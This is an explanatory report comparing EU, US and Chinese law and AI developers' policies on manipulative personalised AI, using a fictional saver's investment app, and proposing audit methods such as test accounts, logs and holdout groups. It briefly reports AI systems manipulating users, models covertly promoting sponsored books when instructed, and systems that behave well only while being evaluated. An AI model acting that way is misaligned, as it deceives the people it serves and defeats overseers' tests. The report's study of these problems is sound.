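The European Union bans manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is likely to, and the ban probably wouldn't cover most versions of the saver's app. The EU's older rules on unfair selling and personal data cover more cases. The United States relies mainly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, plus state laws on particular kinds of chatbots and prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also have their own rules. All these rules are hard to enforce when only one customer sees a given screen.

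### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied since February 2025. It bans anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
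- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, adopted in July 2025, recommend reading the ban narrowly because of these fines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are the most detailed official account of what the conditions mean.

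#### The technique

A technique is purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit a cognitive bias, a psychological vulnerability or the person's situation. One of the Commission's examples is "personalised manipulation", where a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages that cause significant harm.

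A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human feedback rewards them. The chatbot that learned to treat 2% of simulated users differently could therefore meet this condition. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

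The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, according to Recital 29 in the Act's preamble.

#### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

The Commission borrows the idea of material distortion from EU consumer law. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. The authority normally asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group.

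That test works badly when a system writes a message for one person. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider the effect on a specific individual when manipulation is "very tailored". Otherwise a provider could defend a message aimed at an anxious saver by pointing out that most savers aren't anxious.

The Commission considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few savers know how it might affect them. But an app doesn't break the law just because its customers don't know how it works, since it must also substantially impair their ability to make an informed decision.

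#### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29* adds that harm may accumulate over time.

Suppose both funds earn 5% a year, but the managed fund charges the saver one percentage point more. On a first payment of €200, the extra fee is €2 a year. If the saver pays in €200 a month for 30 years, they end up with about €137,000 instead of €163,000. A loss of €26,000 looks significant, but the saver could have switched funds at any time, so the provider would argue that each purchase did little harm and was easy to reverse.

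#### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. But an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these people as less able to protect themselves.

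The European Commission counts temporary unemployment and heavy debt as relevant situations, but not loneliness, because anyone can feel lonely. Targeting predatory loans at people in poor postcodes could therefore break this rule, but choosing offers by someone's phone model generally wouldn't, even though it can indicate their income.

### The four versions of the app under Article 5

No authority has ruled on these fictional cases, so the table is an application of the guidelines.

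| Version of the app | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Significant harm? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate message | No, the fact is true and relevant | Unlikely | Allowed |
| Rushed default | Probably, because it exploits the saver's hurry | Only if the fees build up | Probably allowed |
| Low-mood reminder | Yes | Possible, especially if the saver invests a large sum | The likeliest to break the ban |
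| Commission ranking | The heading is misleading, but a fixed sorting rule may not be AI | Only if the fees build up | Probably outside the Act |

The low-mood reminder closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which a company secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but an authority would still have to show significant harm before imposing a fine. If the saver was deep in debt and the app exploited that, Article 5(1)(b) might also apply.

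The commission ranking, which counted as manipulation on every philosophical definition, may fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and sorting a list by commission requires no inference.

*Recital 29* also protects ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. The Commission contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which it says is transparent, gives relevant and accurate information, and explains the system's objectives. The climate message wouldn't explain those objectives if the app didn't reveal that it chose the message for its expected revenue. That alone wouldn't make the message illegal under Article 5, because the ban has its own conditions.

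The essay *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised an early draft of the Act for covering only subliminal techniques. The final Act covers other techniques too. The essay also called for rules on behavioural experiments without informed consent, and for the law to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. Article 5 has no such rule on experiments and doesn't list those harms separately. A provider that tests sales messages on its customers therefore doesn't break Article 5 merely by failing to ask for their consent.

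### What the AI Act makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but the text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect.

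These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not change. The amendment added two bans to Article 5, concerning sexual images and child abuse material.

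Article 50 mostly concerns disclosing that something comes from AI. It doesn't require the saver's provider to reveal that a message is personalised, that it earns a commission, or that the chatbot is trying to sell something. Yet in the British label experiment, the chatbot lost influence only when people learned its aim as well as that it was AI.

The Act imposes a separate duty to tell people about emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An app that infers a low mood from the meaning of typed messages probably doesn't have to tell anyone.

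### What older EU rules add

The directive on unfair commercial practices is the most useful law for the saver. It bans misleading and aggressive selling, with or without AI, and the European Commission points out that a practice can break it without causing significant harm. A company can break it even with accurate information if the presentation misleads people, so "Top funds" is a risky heading for a list ordered by commission. The directive could also forbid a chatbot from giving 40 true facts about the managed fund while leaving out the cheaper alternative.

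The saver gets further protection because the app sells financial services. A 2023 directive, which EU countries had to apply from June 2026, bans companies that sell these services online from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate customers. It also gives customers who deal with a chatbot the right to ask for a human. Investment firms must also act in their clients' interests. The rushed default may therefore be illegal even if it doesn't do enough harm to break the AI Act.

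The Digital Services Act has a similar ban on manipulative design, but it applies to online platforms, not a company's own app. The ban also excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. The Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the very largest platforms must offer a version of those recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling.

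Data protection law regulates the profile itself. The provider needs a legal basis for using personal data and must tell customers what it uses the data for. Customers can object at any time to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data more tightly, and an inference that someone is depressed may count as health data. The low-mood reminder could therefore break this law even if it persuades nobody.

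The strictest rules on tailoring apply to politics. Since October 2025, companies and campaigns can target online political adverts only with data they collected from the person, and only with that person's explicit consent. They can't use profiles based on special categories of data, which include political opinions, religion and health. Many of the profiles in the persuasion experiments contained such data. But these rules concern advertising, so they may not cover a general assistant that inserts political arguments into its answers.

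### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new rules would apply directly in all 27 EU countries, without separate national versions, and would add nearly twenty fairly specific duties on digital fairness. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

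The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers manipulative design, addictive features, personalised pricing and AI agents that act for people, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes several parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users with too much of the work. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, also see significant advances, but leave open how well the act would protect people from AI agents and personalised prices.

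The case for specific bans is that companies have a lasting incentive to manipulate. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that reward engagement, and that companies' advantages in power and information make such designs easier to deploy. If they are right, penalising one bad design won't help much while the company's software is still optimised for engagement and can find another.

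### The United States and China

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that long predates AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. That makes the unfairness test better suited to the saver's app than one based mainly on harm to one person.

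The FTC has no power over banks, and it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban alone. Its case against Amazon shows that it can still act against manipulative design. But the several pages it took to cancel Prime were easier to examine than a personalised conversation, which investigators might have to reconstruct.

Several states have passed more specific laws:

- Utah restricts advertising in mental health chatbots. Their suppliers can't use what someone types to decide which advert to show or how to present it.
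- New York requires companies that set a price with an algorithm and someone's personal data to say, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The rule covers prices, but not the order or wording of the options.
- California requires companion chatbots to reveal that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human, and requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ordinary customer-service bots are exempt. An older law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.
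- Texas bans AI that someone develops or deploys with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime.

Utah's law comes closest to banning the low-mood reminder, but an investment app isn't a mental health chatbot.

China regulates personalisation more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, and required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

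### What AI companies forbid and test

The European Commission expects the developers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards and to prohibit illegal manipulation in their terms of use. The companies' documents go further in some respects. The companies revise these documents often. The versions compared here date from 2025 and January 2026, except for the earlier tests in the last row.

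| | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by the model | The model must not pursue an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts | The use policy concentrates on deception, such as scams and impersonation | The model must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and businesses can't turn it against their users' basic interests |
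| Persuasion for others | Allowed, but not manipulation or exploiting vulnerabilities | Allowed, but not content meant to deceive | Allowed, but not deception or covert influence operations |
| Politics | No campaigning or lobbying | No misleading claims about democratic processes | Much campaign content is allowed, but not deception or voter targeting |
| Testing | Tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023, then dropped it from its main safety framework in April 2025 | Added harmful manipulation to its main safety framework in September 2025 and tested Gemini 3 Pro for it | Published a persuasion experiment in 2024, but set no persuasion limit in its 2025 safety framework |

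OpenAI is the strictest about who can use its models for politics. Its instructions for the model allow general persuasive political content, but not content that exploits the traits of a particular person or group. Anthropic broadly banned campaign content until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses such as deception and voter targeting. Google DeepMind has the clearest commitment to testing whether a model could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its alert threshold.

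The three companies' testing may differ less than the table suggests. All three have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that they must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI is therefore still committed to assessing manipulation, even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. In the e-book experiment, models from all three companies followed instructions to promote sponsored books covertly. Promoting a decent novel may not break any of these policies, but a model given the same instruction could promote an expensive fund. The developer may also never see the saver's profile or the provider's reward. A test before release can show that a model can manipulate people, but not whether the investment app will use it to do so.

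### Why personalised manipulation is hard to prove

Suppose the app has a million customers. With the standard version, 20% would buy the managed fund, and with the personalised version 23% do. If each buyer pays an extra €20 a year in fees, personalisation costs the app's customers €600,000 a year. But no buyer can tell whether they are among the 30,000 who bought because of personalisation or the 200,000 who would have bought anyway, and hardly anyone would sue over €20.

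Small losses like this can add up. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission expects the Digital Fairness Act to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each of about 450 million people.

To show what the personalised app did, an authority would need a record of what the app showed people, the objective it was maximising, and a comparison with what people would otherwise have seen and chosen. A screenshot from one saver provides only part of that record. If the authority must also prove significant harm under the AI Act, it needs to know what happened to the savers' money. Its task is easier under EU consumer law, where it only has to show that a practice is likely to mislead.

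Financial regulators haven't settled how to deal with increasingly personalised choice environments. The AFM said in 2025 that it still had to examine how to supervise them and their effects on consumers.

### Auditing what only one person sees

#### Test accounts

An auditor can create accounts that are alike except for one feature, then compare what the app shows each one. To test whether the app changes its default for rushed users, the auditor could tap through quickly on half the accounts and slowly on the other half. If the app preselects the managed fund for 60% of the fast accounts and 40% of the slow ones, about 100 accounts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

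This needs no access to the company's software, but it has practical problems. Investment apps check customers' identities, so an outsider can't simply open 200 fake accounts. A new account also has no history of transactions or conversations from which the app could infer debt or sadness. The European Commission also mentions AI systems that learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave well until the evaluation ends.

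Real customers could fill part of this gap by donating their records. Under data protection law, EU residents can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and an auditor could compare the copies that volunteers provide. However, volunteers may not be typical customers, and the records won't necessarily show which other messages the app could have sent.

#### Mandatory logs

A useful log would record what the saver saw, which profile and objective the app used, what alternatives it had, and what the saver did next. For generated text, the log would have to include the text itself and the version of the model that wrote it.

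The log should also record the probability with which the app chose each version. Suppose the app sends evening reminders to 900 of 1,000 savers in a low mood, chosen at random, and none to the other 100. If 180 of the 900 buy the fund and 10 of the 100 do, the purchase rates are 20% and 10%. An auditor can estimate that reminding all 1,000 would produce 200 sales and reminding none would produce 100. If the probabilities differ between savers, the auditor can weight each saver's result by one divided by the probability of the version they received. The method fails if the app always sent the reminder, because the log would then include nobody who went without one.

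The AI Act will require automatic logs only from high-risk systems. These include AI intended to influence how people vote, for which the European Parliament and Council have postponed the requirement until 2 December 2027. Software that recommends funds isn't on the high-risk list. Logs create a privacy risk, since a record of everything the app inferred about a saver could help anyone who wants to manipulate the saver. Auditors would need secure access, and companies would need to delete the records after a fixed period.

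#### Randomised holdout groups

The most direct method is to keep a random group of customers on a standard version and compare their results with everyone else's. In the example with a million customers, a 5% holdout would contain 50,000 people. If 20% of the holdout and 23% of the other customers bought the managed fund, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The provider could also compare fees and how many savers later sold the fund.

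Experiments could measure how much personalisation changed sales and whether it cost customers money, without anyone having to decide which customers it had influenced. Companies already run such experiments to measure revenue, so also measuring harm wouldn't require much new technology. The law could require companies to keep the results and show them to a regulator.

The regulator would have to check the standard version too, since a provider could make personalisation look good by comparing it with something worse. If the holdout group also saw the commission ranking, the comparison would miss the harm the ranking does. If the app helps most savers but exploits the few who are in a low mood, the average can hide that harm. The auditor therefore has to compare those savers separately, which is possible only if the provider has recorded which customers it thought were in a low mood.
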